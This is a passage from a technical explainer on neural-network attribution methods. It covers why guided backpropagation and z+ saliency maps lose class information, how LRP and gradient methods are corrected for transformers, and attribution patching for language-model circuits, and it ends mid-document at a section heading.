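Their theoretical argument for why the maps ignore the class in trained networks is weaker. They compared the weights of two units in the first dense layer, found that the histograms nearly matched, and inferred that any two units would produce almost the same map. But matching histograms don't imply similar maps, since the weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have identical histograms and opposite effects, so the conclusion rests mainly on experiments. In 10,000 ImageNet images, switching between randomly chosen class logits changed guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps far less than gradient maps. When a tiny adversarial change to a panda image made VGG-16 label it a busby (a tall fur hat), the gradient map changed substantially and the other two did not.

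The images recovered from a ResNet-50 also had a grid-like texture. Nie and colleagues tentatively attributed this to skip connections, but the strided convolutions described earlier are at least as likely a cause.

### How positive matrices lose the class

The theorem on image recovery covers only rules that filter signals at the ReLUs. For the z⁺ rule, Sixt and colleagues found a different reason why the saliency map does not depend on the class.

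With the input fixed, the z⁺ rule multiplies the scores by one matrix per layer, and no matrix has a negative entry. Suppose the scores start on two units, one for "cat" and one for "dog". At every layer, the first unit sends 70% of its score to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit sends 40% and 60%. The matrix for one layer, and the product for two, are

A = [0.7 0.4; 0.3 0.6], A² = [0.61 0.52; 0.39 0.48],

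where a semicolon starts a new row. The top left entry of A², for instance, is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.61. The first column shows where a score of 1 for "cat" ends up, and the second does the same for "dog".

| Layers crossed | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |
| 8 | (0.57146, 0.42854) | (0.57139, 0.42861) |

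Each layer multiplies the difference between the maps by 0.3. If the "dog" logit is twice as large, its map is twice as bright, but rescaling the maps for display removes that difference too.

Changing the 0.4 in A to −0.4 prevents this. After four layers the columns are about (−0.07, 0.24) and (−0.32, −0.15), which are 99° apart.

Multiplying one non-negative matrix by another gives columns that are weighted sums of the first matrix's columns, with no negative weights, so the new columns lie within the cone spanned by the old ones. Sixt and colleagues prove that this cone narrows to a single direction as the number of layers grows. In the limit, every column is a multiple of one vector, so the matrix has rank 1. The layers above can then only rescale the saliency map or flip its sign.

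The proof assumes that the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. It also applies to an infinite chain of matrices, whereas a real network has a limited number of layers. In simulations with random positive matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16, the columns became identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications, which suggests that the limited depth hardly matters.

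Convolutions slow the convergence of the scores. A 1×1 convolution never mixes positions, so the scores converge separately at each location. The layers above can therefore still change how bright each location is. Larger filters overlap and spread the convergence across the image. In ResNet-50, the last feature maps have only 7×7 positions, so a few 3×3 convolutions cover them all.

### Measuring the convergence

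To measure how much information a real network loses in the backward pass, Sixt and colleagues replaced the scores at an upper layer with two random vectors, propagated both backward, and measured the cosine similarity between them along the way. A similarity of 1 means that nothing above the upper layer affects the direction of the result any longer. They used five random vectors for each of 200 images.

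In VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the z⁺ rule, guided backpropagation, the DeconvNet and RectGrad all reached a similarity of at least 0.99. The z⁺ rule was among the fastest to converge, with a median similarity above 0.999999 even in a six-layer network. Basic LRP, which equals gradient × input in these networks, did not converge, and neither did DeepLIFT.

Sixt and colleagues used the z⁺ rule on VGG-16 to explain "Persian cat" and then "King Charles spaniel" for the same photograph. After they rescaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the maps differed by only 0.000371 in L1 norm (a measure based on absolute differences). More generally, converging methods gave nearly identical maps for the correct class and a random one, with a structural similarity close to 1, whereas the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

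RectGrad's results contradict Kim and colleagues' earlier claim that the image-recovery theorem does not apply to it. They had argued that RectGrad's thresholds vary between layers and depend on products that are not normally distributed. They also showed that its maps changed considerably under adversarial attacks. But such an attack changes gates throughout the network, while choosing a different logit changes only the signal that backpropagation starts from, so a map can change under attack and still not depend on the choice of logit.

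According to Sixt and colleagues, few people noticed the problem before because standard image datasets mostly show one object per photograph. An outline of the only animal in the picture looks like a good explanation for any animal class. Other research at the time suggested that image classifiers relied more on texture than on shape, which makes maps full of contours suspicious.

### How DeepLIFT escapes

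DeepLIFT, which replaces derivatives with finite differences, also keeps separate positive and negative scores, but unlike the z⁺ rule, it lets them mix. A negative weight turns a negative score from the layer above into a positive score in the layer below, and vice versa. The matrices therefore have entries of both signs, and the columns need not become parallel.

Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the mixing, so that positive scores passed only through positive weights and negative scores only through negative ones. This version converged, as the theory predicts, since the positive chain consists of non-negative matrices and, in the negative chain, the product of two non-positive matrices is non-negative.

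Scores can still converge when a backward rule allows some negative entries. LRP's alpha-beta rule gives positive contributions a weight of α and negative ones a weight of −β, with α − β = 1 to keep the total the same. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) recommends a setting in which negative scores mark evidence against the prediction. With the common choice of α = 2 and β = 1, the scores still converged. With α = 5 and β = 4, they converged less strongly in VGG-16, but the maps were noisier, so much of the maps' neat appearance seems to depend on losing information about the class.

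### Does the theory behind z⁺ support it?

Supporters of the z⁺ rule often justify it with deep Taylor decomposition, which explains each unit by comparing its inputs with a nearby "root point" where the unit's score is zero. The method then credits each input with its weight multiplied by its distance from the root.

A single unit has many root points, and they lead to different explanations. At (2, 1), the first unit of the small network has the value 2x₁ − x₂ = 3.

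| Root point | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 4 | −1 |
| (2, 4) | 0 | 3 |

Each of the three pairs adds up to 3. The first root gives the z⁺ rule, the second gives gradient × input, and the third attributes the entire value to x₂, even though x₂ lowers it.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, show that this freedom to choose root points is a serious problem in deep networks. If the root points stay constant under small changes in a layer's input, the theory reduces to a form of gradient × input. If they may depend on the input, they can be chosen to produce any explanation. The theory also requires each root point to lie in the same linear region as the input, but Sixt and Landgraf found many outside it in a small network. The z⁺ rule may still be useful in practice, but the Taylor theorem does not show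 that its scores are correct.

### Maps as information from the input

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) defend these maps in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They argue that the maps show which input information the network used, and that people are wrong to read them as importance scores.

Their theory covers guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z⁺ rule together. A map is aligned with the image if the two have a high cosine similarity. In a ReLU network without biases, the dot product of a layer's input and the signal propagated back to it equals the sum, over the layer's active units, of each unit's output times the signal it receives. The outputs are never negative, so dropping negative signals cannot lower this sum. At (1, 1.5) in the two-unit network, for example, guided backpropagation raises the dot product from 1 to 1.5 and the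 cosine similarity from 0.07 to 0.12.

Zheng and colleagues prove that all these rules approximately recover the input from one wide random layer, provided that the weights favour no direction. The 2018 image-recovery theorem required normally distributed weights. They also prove that signals matching a layer's activations give better alignment in the layer below than random signals do, so the effect can build up from layer to layer. This second proof assumes that the units' weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, which is nearly true in a random VGG-16 but less so in a trained one. In VGG-16, the maps did become more similar to the image as they switched more layers to a modified rule, starting from the top.

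They also tested a rival account, in which convergence to rank 1 makes the upper layers irrelevant. If that were so, they reasoned, deleting weights in those layers should matter as little as randomising them. But when they kept only 0.25% of the input connections in a dense layer, or only the first row and column of each convolution filter, the maps lost much of their content. This counts against the broad claim that no change to the upper layers can affect the map. It doesn't refute the rank-1 theorem, because deleting so many weights may well create the zero columns and right angles that the theorem excludes.

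The theory can help locate where a network loses information. Sending a layer's activations back down the network, in place of the usual signal, shows what information survived up to that layer. In VGG-16, colour disappeared in the lower layers, and the background branches around a bird disappeared in the higher ones. When the network labelled a photograph of a magnifying glass as a bathtub, the same technique showed a drain-like shape and a human figure becoming more prominent from layer to layer.

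### Does this rescue them as explanations of a class?

The defence reinterprets these maps as showing what the network processed. That would explain why a map outlines both a cat and a dog, since the network presumably processed both. But the map still doesn't explain why the network chose "cat" over "dog", because the map for "dog" looks the same.

Even "information the network used" overstates what these maps show. The map from an untrained network with random weights shows nearly the whole photograph, although the network's output is meaningless. The detail in that map shows only what passed through the gates. A map can also omit information the network did use. At (1, 3) in the two-unit network, the output depends on both inputs, but guided backpropagation returns zeros because the only active unit lowers the output.

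Zheng and colleagues propose testing a saliency map by feeding it back into the network as an input image and measuring how much the evidence for the class changes. They did this with guided backpropagation maps and a ResNet18 that classified 92.47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The results fell into two groups, and the original prediction was more likely to be right in the group where the map alone preserved the decision.

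This is a useful finding about the network, but it doesn't make the map specific to a class. If the maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical, feeding either one back into the network gives nearly the same answer. A map calculated to explain "dog" could therefore be mistaken for sufficient evidence for "cat". A fair comparison would include a plain edge drawing of the photograph, made without the network, since that might preserve some of the network's decisions too.

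Good scores in occlusion tests have the same limitation. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants predicted the effect of blurring parts of an image better than gradients did. When a photograph has one main object, blurring its outline would lower the score of almost any correct class, so a map can do well even if it does not depend on the class it is meant to explain. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a map which hardly depends on the network's weights cannot by itself support strong claims about that network's reasoning.

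### What the LRP researchers changed

Researchers who work on LRP now usually combine rules. The composite version uses basic LRP, which keeps negative scores, in the dense layers near the output, and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) demonstrates this on a network that estimates age from faces. For one photograph, baldness counted in favour of both the youngest group (0 to 2) and the oldest (over 60) but against the group from 25 to 32, a difference that a map insensitive to the class could not show.

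Many people now use the gamma rule for the convolutional layers. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) describes the rule, which replaces each weight w with w + γw⁺ before dividing up the score, so positive weights count 1 + γ times as much. For the input (2, 1), the first hidden unit in the small network has a score of 9 to divide between its inputs.

| γ | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
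| 0 | 12 | −3 |
| 0.01 | 11.96 | −2.96 |
| 1 | 10.29 | −1.29 |
| Infinite | 9 | 0 |

The gamma rule moves from basic LRP towards z⁺ as γ increases. Binder and colleagues decreased γ from 1.0 to 0.01 across the convolutional layers of VGG-16 and used basic LRP in the dense layers. The simple gamma rule assumes that inputs and activations are non-negative. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) uses a generalised form that treats negative inputs and activations symmetrically.

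Sixt and colleagues had already tested composite rules that used the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, and these only partly solved the problem. In VGG-16, the class signal survived the dense layers but began to converge in the convolutions. It could brighten or dim whole regions but not change which details appeared within them. ResNet-50 has only one dense layer, and an averaging step sends the same signal from it to every position, so the composite rule did not prevent convergence across the whole image. These tests did not include the gamma rule. A small γ near the output should preserve more of the class signal, but γ = 1 discards much of the negative evidence, so the rule's effect needs to be measured in each network.

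As a remedy, *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) subtracts a map for the opposing classes from the map for the chosen one. In the cat and dog example with four layers, subtraction leaves about (0.008, −0.008). If the software then sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest, a difference of less than 1% makes the first pixel appear at full brightness. That difference is real in this example, but after many more layers it would be hard to distinguish from rounding error.

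The dispute has continued. Arras and colleagues reported in 2022 that deep Taylor maps did not have the problems found two years earlier. Sixt and Landgraf, who studied the reproducibility of that work, think it illustrates how hard it is to judge explanations by experiment.

Anyone using one of these rules can check for this problem with a photograph that contains two objects the network recognises. They can compute a map for each class with the same settings and compare the maps before any subtraction. If both maps highlight the same object, or each highlights the two objects equally, they do not show why the network preferred one class to the other.

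## Transformers: normalisation, attention, gating and patches

Researchers designed most of these backward rules for convolutional networks with ReLUs. In such a network, basic LRP gives the same scores as gradient × input, and if the network has no biases, the scores add up to the output. Neither property holds in transformers, because they multiply and divide quantities that all depend on the input.

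A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are pieces of words in a text or square patches in an image. It represents each token as a vector of several hundred numbers or more. Its layers alternate between attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and small feedforward networks, or MLPs, which process each token separately. Skip connections add each block's output to its input.

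In an attention block, learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the block takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key, applies softmax to get weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the values.

Most MLPs in transformers use GELU or SiLU instead of ReLU. Both multiply their input by a gate that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the input increases. Many language models use SwiGLU, which multiplies the outputs of two parallel branches. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a token's vector and divides the result by its standard deviation. A simpler version, RMSNorm, only divides by the root mean square.

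### Why the scores stop adding up

The function f = x·x returns 9 when x is 3. Its derivative there is 6, so gradient × input gives 18, twice the output. In general, suppose that multiplying the input by t multiplies the output by tᵏ. Differentiating f(tx) = tᵏf(x) with respect to t, at t = 1, gives

Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ = k f(x).

A ReLU network without biases has k = 1, which gives completeness. The product of two such networks has k = 2, and their quotient has k = 0. Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove the same for networks with biases, provided the sum includes a term for each bias.

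According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), each passage through a gated MLP doubles a path's attribution. This distorts the map because paths through a transformer cross different numbers of products, whereas doubling every score would leave relative brightness unchanged. A path through ten gated MLPs would count 1,024 times too much compared with one that bypasses them all through skip connections.

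Normalisation has the opposite effect. A simplified version divides a vector by its length, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). If the output is the first number, 0.6, its gradient at (3, 4) is (0.128, −0.096). Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero. Doubling the input would leave the output at 0.6, so k is 0.

Software adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that the scores below a normalisation layer then add up to ε/(ε + variance) times those above it. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and a variance of 1, the total below the layer is about a hundred-thousandth of the total above. Most current transformers normalise just before the final output weights, so gradient × input scores taken before this last normalisation add up to almost zero, however large the logit is.

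Attention can make gradient × input scores add up to more than the output. Suppose a block has two tokens, 1 and −1, each serving as both key and value, and a query of 1. The dot products are 1 and −1, softmax turns them into weights of 0.881 and 0.119, and the output is 0.881 − 0.119 = 0.762. The scores of the two tokens and the query add up to 1.602. Ali and colleagues trace the excess to the covariance between the dot products and the values under the attention weights. Here the excess is 0.840, twice the covariance of 0.420.

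Ali and colleagues also compared the sum of the scores with the output in trained transformers. In a model that classified handwritten digits, the two were almost anticorrelated, so a higher output tended to come with a lower total.

Gated activations cause smaller errors. For an input of 1, SiLU returns 0.731 and gradient × input gives 0.928, which is 27% too high. For an input of 5, it is only about 3% too high, because the gate is almost fully open and hardly changes.

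Integrated gradients satisfies completeness in theory, but normalisation makes the method hard to compute accurately. Along the path from a zero baseline, the output of a normalisation layer rises almost immediately and then stays flat. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, fifty evenly spaced steps capture about 2% of the rise. Mehri and colleagues prove that no fixed number of steps can avoid such errors in general. In their tests on seven vision transformers, integrated gradients with 50 steps missed the output by 6.2 on average, compared with 8.3 for gradient × input.

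### Detaching

Ali and colleagues proposed treating the attention weights and the normalising denominator as constants in the backward pass. The forward pass doesn't change, and in PyTorch each quantity needs only one call to `detach`. Both layers are then linear in what remains, so gradient × input again adds up to the output, apart from the share due to biases. In the normalisation example, detaching the length gives scores of (0.6, 0).

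Detaching is a modified backward rule, but unlike guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule, it keeps negative signals. It gives the exact gradient of the network with its attention weights and denominators held at their current values. This fixed version matches the real network at the current input but may diverge from it quickly elsewhere.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object to cutting off the softmax. They divide the score of each product equally between its factors, so half goes to the values and half to the attention weights. The half that reaches the weights then continues through the softmax to the queries and keys. If the softmax outputs are sᵢ, their scores are Rᵢ and the softmax inputs are zᵢ, each input receives

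zᵢ (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ).

These scores need not add up to the total passed back to the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues defend this mismatch by pointing out that softmax returns equal weights even when all its inputs are zero. They argue that this default output acts like a bias, which should absorb part of the score.

These are the scores for the two-token example:

| Method | Token with value 1 | Token with value −1 | Query | Sum |
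|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.091 | 0.091 | 0.420 | 1.602 |
| Attention weights detached | 0.881 | −0.119 | 0 | 0.762 |
| AttnLRP | 0.493 | −0.007 | 0.105 | 0.591 |
| Fall in output after removal | 1.762 | −0.238 | 0.762 | – |

The last row comes from masking each token in turn, or setting the query to zero. Gradient × input gives the second token a positive score, although removing that token would raise the output. Detaching gives both tokens the correct sign, but it gives the query a score of zero, even though the output would be zero without the query.

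LibraGrad extends detaching to the rest of the network:

- **Attention:** the weights are constant, as in Ali and colleagues' method.
- **GELU and SiLU:** the gate is constant, so the backward pass multiplies by the gate instead of the slope.
- **SwiGLU:** each branch receives half of its usual gradient.
- **Layer normalisation:** the standard deviation is constant.

Mehri and colleagues prove that, with all four rules in place, the input and bias terms add up exactly to the output. Their theorem also shows that this property, completeness, does not determine how credit is split between the factors of a product. If both factors are complete functions, any two coefficients that add up to 1 preserve completeness. For example, if the output is 2 × 3 = 6, the factors can receive 3 and 3, 6 and 0, or 1 and 5. LibraGrad uses a coefficient of one half for each SwiGLU branch because both branches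 are complete, and zero for the attention weights because the softmax is not complete.

### One recipe for several methods

The methods look different in their original papers, some of which define a separate rule for every layer. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove that LRP with detached attention and AttnLRP are both gradient × input with a few layers rewritten. For AttnLRP's equal split, they replace a product ab with

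½ab + [½ab],

where the square brackets mark the detached part. The value is still ab, but the derivative with respect to a falls from b to b/2. AttnLRP's softmax rule needs no rewriting because it already equals gradient × input. The simpler version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software on the two language models they timed.

Arras and colleagues then tested the methods on subject-verb agreement, using about 29,000 sentences with at least one noun of the opposite grammatical number between the subject and the verb, such as "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet are". They used each method to attribute the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms to the input tokens, and counted how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

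| Method | BERT-base | GPT2-small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with detached attention | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Size of the plain gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

On GPT2-small, gradient × input did slightly worse than random scores, so the corrections make a large difference. But neither way of handling the softmax is best in every case, and on BERT the size of the plain gradient did as well as AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking of methods changes between models with such similar components.

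### Which correction matters most

Normalisation seems to matter more than attention. Ali and colleagues tested each correction on nine classification datasets, mostly text, with a version of the insertion test. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, gradient × input scored 0.847. Detaching only the attention weights raised the score to 0.855, detaching only the normalisation raised it to 0.907, and detaching both raised it to 0.908. Once the normalisation was detached, also detaching the attention weights added at most 0.015 on any dataset.

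Mehri and colleagues removed their corrections one at a time from a small vision transformer, EVA2-S. They ran a deletion test on FullGrad+, which sums gradient × input maps and bias terms from every layer. The score here was how much predictions worsened.

| Corrections used | Deletion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| All | 74.1 |
| All except GELU and SiLU | 74.0 |
| All except SwiGLU | 69.8 |
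| All except attention | 68.0 |
| All except attention and normalisation | 63.6 |
| All except normalisation | 55.3 |
| None | 50.9 |

When normalisation was left uncorrected, correcting attention lowered the score from 63.6 to 55.3. The errors can partly cancel, so adding detach calls one by one may make a network's maps worse before they improve. LibraGrad also improved maps of MLP-Mixer, an image network without attention, which supports Mehri and colleagues' view that attention is not the root of the problem.

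How much LibraGrad helps depends on the attribution method it corrects. Mehri and colleagues tested it on ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, and averaged the deletion score over four datasets of 1,000 images each. LibraGrad raised the score of FullGrad+ from 48.1 to 62.8, but raised that of gradient × input only from 37.0 to 38.1. A random ranking scored 26.9, and the raw attention weights, which don't use gradients, scored 43.1.

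On MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays, the corrections lowered the score for gradient × input from 25.5 to 21.6. They also lowered some scores for overlap with the object's outline, including that of a Grad-CAM variant on DeiT3-H, which fell from 60.3 to 46.7. Mehri and colleagues therefore overstate their improvement when they call it universal. On seven other transformers, the average score for gradient × input rose from 30.7 to 45.1, a much larger gain than on ViT-B, so ViT-B may be an unfavourable case.

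The X-ray result shows that restoring completeness does not always improve a ranking. LibraGrad reduced the average completeness error of FullGrad, the version that counts only the input and the biases, from 11.0 to 0.0, but its rules guarantee zero error whatever the map looks like. Completeness error is more informative for methods without such a guarantee. Ali and colleagues' method, which aims at completeness, had an error of 1,233 on EVA2-S. Repeated doubling may be part of the cause, because the method's two corrections do not cover SwiGLU, but the error was also large on transformers such as BEiT2-L.

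Some of the output score may also be due to the tokens' positions. Attention alone ignores token order, so transformers add information about each token's place in the sequence. *Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier LRP rules for transformers overlook this positional encoding, which breaks completeness and leaves out positional evidence. A map over words or pixels has no obvious place to show a score for position, even when word order decided the output.

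### What detached attention leaves out

If the backward pass treats the attention weights as constants, a saliency map credits a token for the information it supplied but not for directing attention to another token. Suppose a language model reads "Ann chose red. Bob chose blue. The colour Bob chose was" and answers "blue". The answer may come from the value at "blue", selected by a query formed from the second "Bob". The map could then give the second "Bob" little or no relevance, although replacing it with "Ann" would change the answer to "red".

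The omission matters when people use attributions to look for bias. Ali and colleagues applied their method to a DistilBERT sentiment classifier to score the names in film reviews. They found no consistent difference between male and female names, but common Western male names such as "Lee" and "Barry" pushed the prediction furthest towards positive. A name could also affect the prediction by changing how much weight other words receive, and these scores would omit that effect.

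*Playing the network backward* (2026) treats value-only attribution as answering a narrower question, in which the attention pattern is taken as given. This is a sensible reading of the scores, and it means that a low score is not evidence that a word had no influence.

Passing scores back to the queries and keys does not reliably solve the problem. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared LRP scores with how much BERT's output changed when each token was masked. On SST, the correlation was 0.52 with the attention weights detached and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On IMDB, which has longer film reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Detaching the attention weights helped mainly in the middle and later layers.

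They suggest two reasons. First, AttnLRP assigns scores even to weight that a token receives only because softmax spreads its weights evenly by default. Second, when several dot products are large but similar, the local derivative of the softmax is a poor guide to the effect of removing a token.

But masking is an imperfect standard. It removes a token's value from every attention block, which favours a method that scores only values. In the two-token example, the tokens' detached scores are exactly half the changes caused by masking, while the query's score is zero instead of 0.762. Masking also misses redundant words, like any test that blanks out one feature at a time. When You and colleagues used a deletion test instead, AttnLRP was slightly ahead on SST, at 0.83 against 0.79, and behind on IMDB.

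AttnLRP's equal split also makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication, as You and colleagues show with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies the first two numbers first, the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, they are 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives each number 8 in both cases. Two small attention networks without softmax computed the same function in different orders, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Detaching has a similar problem, since someone has to choose which factor of a product to treat as constant.

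### Patch grids in vision transformers

A vision transformer's pixel-level saliency map is often covered by a grid, which corrected backward rules do not remove. These networks typically cut an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 and multiply every patch by the same matrix E. This is a strided convolution whose windows do not overlap, like the 2 by 2 kernel that produced a checkerboard earlier.

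If g is the gradient that reaches a patch's token, the gradient at the patch's pixels is Eᵀg, where E is the patch-embedding matrix. Two patches with the same g get the same texture, whatever the photograph shows. If one patch's g is three times its neighbour's, its texture is three times as bright, and the brightness changes abruptly at the border. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, but the noise doesn't move the patch borders, so the grid remains in the average.

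Many methods avoid the texture by computing one score per patch and enlarging the resulting 14 by 14 map. This map cannot show anything smaller than a patch, and it may still look blocky. Achtibat and colleagues found checkerboards in Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. Rollout doesn't start from a particular logit, so its map is the same for every class.

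In vision transformers, AttnLRP works at the level of pixels and uses the gamma rule to suppress noise. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the noise to gradient shattering in deep models, but they found no visible noise in language models, which are often deeper. Text maps may look cleaner partly because they add up all the numbers in a token's vector, which averages out much of the noise, while image maps show every pixel.

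### Separating the transformation from its variation

*DAVE*, a paper from February 2026, combines detaching with averaging in order to get pixel maps without the grid. It writes each layer as

F(X) = L(X)X + B,

where L(X) is a linear operation that the layer chooses on the basis of its input X, and B is a bias. For attention, L contains the attention weights. For normalisation it contains the division by the standard deviation, and for GELU the gate. By the product rule, a small change dX in the input changes the output by

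dF = L(X) dX + (dL) X.

The paper calls L(X) the effective transformation and the other term the operator variation. In the earlier normalisation example, gradient × input gave (0.384, −0.384). The effective transformation contributes (0.6, 0) to those scores, and the operator variation contributes (−0.216, −0.384), which sums to −0.6 and cancels the effective transformation's total of 0.6.

DAVE keeps the effective transformation and drops the operator variation. In the backward pass, this means detaching every input-dependent quantity except the signal itself. The paper's reason is that the variation term can magnify tiny fluctuations, such as the earlier ripple of 0.01 sin(1000x). If a gate equals 1 plus that ripple, the derivative of the gated output near x = 1 swings between about −9 and 11, while the effective transformation stays within 1% of 1.

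Dropping the variation makes sense for studying how the network processed this input, but not for studying how a small change could alter the output, because the variation is part of the true derivative.

### Averaging over rotated and noisy copies

The effective transformation still contains the patch grid. DAVE blurs the grid by computing maps for altered copies of the photograph, moving each map back into place, and averaging them. This is similar to the use of shifted copies described earlier for convolutional networks.

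DAVE rotates copies of the image by up to 20 degrees in either direction. This moves pixels near the centre only slightly. A pixel 10 pixels from the centre moves by at most about 3.5 pixels. DAVE also shifts the copies by up to a tenth of the image's width and height (22 pixels, which is more than the width of a patch) and flips half of them from left to right.

The paper bases this step on the Reynolds operator, which averages over a complete group of transformations and keeps exactly the part of the map that moves with the image. DAVE averages only over a limited range of transformations. The paper proves that this preserves any component that moves perfectly with the image and never increases the map's overall size. The proof does not establish whether everything else is an artefact.

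Each copy also receives noise, as in SmoothGrad, but DAVE averages the effective transformation instead of the full gradient. For ordinary transformers it draws t between 0 and 0.5 and uses

(1 − t)x + √(1 − (1 − t)²) ε,

where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. At t = 0.5, the photograph has half its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87. On the usual ImageNet scale, that is like adding noise of about 36% of the pixel range to a photograph at full contrast, well above the 10% to 20% recommended for SmoothGrad. DAVE averages 50 copies and finally multiplies the result by the original pixels.

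### How well DAVE localises objects

The paper tested DAVE with two localisation metrics. One is the grid version of the pointing game, with four photographs per grid, so a uniform map scores 25%. The other, the energy pointing game, measures the percentage of the map's saliency that falls inside a box around the object in an ordinary photograph.

| Network | Grid: gradient × input | Grid: best rival | Grid: DAVE | Energy: best rival | Energy: DAVE |
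|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 32.67 | 58.40 | 60.19 | 80.82 | 78.60 |
| DeiT-B | 30.25 | 55.47 | 63.52 | 79.62 | 82.23 |
| DeiT-III-B | 30.01 | 53.84 | 65.76 | 81.94 | 82.43 |
| DINO ViT-B | 33.28 | 49.99 | 51.33 | 82.26 | 83.38 |

Gradient × input barely beat a uniform map on the grid test. DAVE's clearest win was on DeiT-III-B, where it scored 65.76 against 53.84 for AttnLRP. On the energy test its lead was small, and on ViT-B it trailed Chefer-LRP, an older method that combines attention maps with gradients and works patch by patch. Drawing a box around an object does not require fine detail, so a pixel-level method has less to gain on the energy test.

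These comparisons don't show whether DAVE's backward rule is better than AttnLRP's, because DAVE averages 50 passes over rotated and noisy copies of the image, while AttnLRP uses one pass. AttnLRP might also improve with the same averaging. The paper also shows that DAVE's maps change less than AttnLRP's when the photograph is rotated by 5 degrees and shifted by several pixels, but DAVE already averages over such changes.

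The built-in explanation of a B-cos network is already an effective transformation, so testing DAVE on these networks helps to isolate the effect of averaging. DAVE raised the grid score of a B-cos vision transformer from 79.67 to 84.00 and its energy score from 69.41 to 78.55. The gains were smaller in a version that starts with ordinary convolutions instead of a single patch step, where the grid score rose from 87.66 to 88.43 and the energy score from 75.61 to 79.63. Averaging therefore helps by itself, and it helps more when the network cuts the image directly into patches.

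With detaching, the map's scores add up to the output, apart from the biases. Averaging generally loses this property, because DAVE multiplies the original image by transformations computed on altered copies, and localisation scores do not measure the loss. Flipped copies are also unsuitable when left and right affect the answer, because half of the map would then describe the network's response to a different case. A flipped photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but flipping a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side, and flipping a road sign reverses its arrow.

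## Gradient errors when attributing to parts of a language model

Researchers can also use gradients to score the parts inside a language model, such as MLP neurons and attention heads (the separate attention operations that run in parallel in each attention block). They use these scores to look for a circuit, a small set of components that together produce one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. There is an accepted way to measure a component's true effect, so researchers can measure the gradient's error.

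### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching uses two prompts to measure a component's effect on a model's output. In an example from *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), the first prompt names the city Barcelona and asks for the country, and the second does the same for Beijing. The researcher runs both prompts and stores every component's activation. They then rerun the Barcelona prompt, replace one component's activation with its activation from the Beijing run, and let all later layers recompute. The component's effect is the resulting change in a chosen output M, such as the log-probability of "Spain" or the difference between two logits.

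Each component needs its own run, which soon takes too much computation. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, counting each neuron once per token.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. If a component's activation is a on the first prompt and a + δ on the second, the estimate is

Δ̂ = ∇M · δ,

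with the gradient taken on the first prompt. For a neuron with a derivative of 0.5 whose activation would fall from 2 to −1, the estimate is 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5. The whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. It is gradient × input with the second prompt as the baseline and the sign reversed.

People usually run attribution patching first and then check the highest-scoring components with activation patching. This reveals which of those scores are too high, but components whose scores are far too low are never checked. Kramár and colleagues therefore concentrated on these false negatives and found two common causes.

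### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

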